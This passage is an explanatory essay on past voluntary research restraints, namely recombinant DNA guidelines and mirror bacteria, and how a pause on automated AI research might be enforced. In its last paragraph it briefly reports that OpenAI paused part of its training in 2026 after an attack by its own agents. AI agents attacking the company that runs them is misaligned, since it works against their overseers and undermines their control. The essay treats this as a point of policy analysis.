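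Commercial competition tested the new rules. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The breach did no known harm, but it happened less than a year after the guidelines were issued, in a small field where most people wanted them to work.

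More recently, in December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. They thought the ability to create them was at least ten years away. The restriction is easy to define because an organism's molecules either are mirror images of the usual ones or aren't. The scientists exempted research on individual mirror molecules. Nobody has created a mirror bacterium, but the technology doesn't exist yet, so this is weak evidence that the restraint would last once it does.

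Automated AI research has few of these advantages. Companies already depend on it daily, and their investors expect it to make money. The coding agents that help build the next model are the same products that customers use for ordinary software, so stopping their use in research would not remove the ability. Rivals can't easily tell from outside what a data centre is doing. The main similarity is that only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on a small number of chip suppliers. A government could use that dependence to enforce a restriction, much as public funders used their grants.

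The closest equivalent to the 1974 request would be a short pause with a fixed end date. It could cover one practice, such as letting AI plan and run large training experiments without a person approving each one, and end with a meeting to set permanent rules. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 shows that a company can stop part of its training at short notice. But OpenAI was responding to an attack by its own agents and could check its own compliance, while a joint pause would also need inspectors that rival companies trusted.
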